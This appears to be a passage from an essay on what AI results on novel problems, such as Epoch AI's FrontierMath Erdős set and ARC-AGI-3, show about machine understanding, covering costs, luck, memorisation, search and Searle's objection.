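Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and that four other models solved none. Astra proved one conjecture for $247 and disproved another for $218 by finding a counterexample. It solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varied methods.

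Those five solutions cost Epoch more than $220,000, including failed attempts, though no successful attempt cost more than $1,384. Someone who saw only the successes would therefore greatly overestimate how easily Astra solves such problems. Luck mattered too, since Astra solved one problem in all six attempts but another in only one of three.

Failure on these problems is weak evidence against understanding, because nearly every mathematician would fail too. A model may also find a proof but be unable to write it in Lean within the budget. When an OpenAI model solved a different Erdős problem, the proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version had 1.2 million lines. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many in a single release of proofs from OpenAI. The fixed-budget score doesn't measure the most that machines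 can do.

A success is much stronger evidence, because a stored answer cannot explain it. But a new answer does not by itself show understanding. Schaeffer's team also settled an open question when their computer proved that checkers is a draw, largely by repeating a few simple operations. They wrote their program for that one question, though, while Epoch gave a general model 68 questions from different areas, so Astra's builders contributed less to each answer. To judge how much Astra contributed, mathematicians could look in the proofs for ideas that help with other problems.

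### What a new problem leaves open

A new problem rules out memorised answers, because nobody can store the answer to a question that does not exist yet. The system may still have practised on similar problems, and a tester usually can't see what a company used for training. Practice is not always a shortcut, since a child who has done hundreds of sums may have learnt how to add. Whether it is one depends on how far the ability extends beyond the problems the system practised.

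GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the public puzzles in the first ARC set, but scored only 0.2% to 0.5% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Whatever they had learnt from the coloured grids of the first set helped them little in the coloured games. The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because the games are scored much more harshly and the models played them without the memory features that later helped Astra.

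A machine can also still use search on unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a machine takes in a game, so blind trial and error scores badly, but it does not count calculation. In another harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote its own programs to model each game and search for a solution, and it could try out moves in them without lowering its score. Once it had the right model of the game, the rest of its work resembled Deep Blue's. But Deep Blue's engineers had given it the rules of chess, while Astra had to discover each game's rules from what happened on the screen. Discovering the rules is better evidence of understanding in the third sense than the search that followed.

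Testing a machine on new problems does not rebut Searle's objection, because he already assumes that the room can answer any question, including one nobody has asked before.
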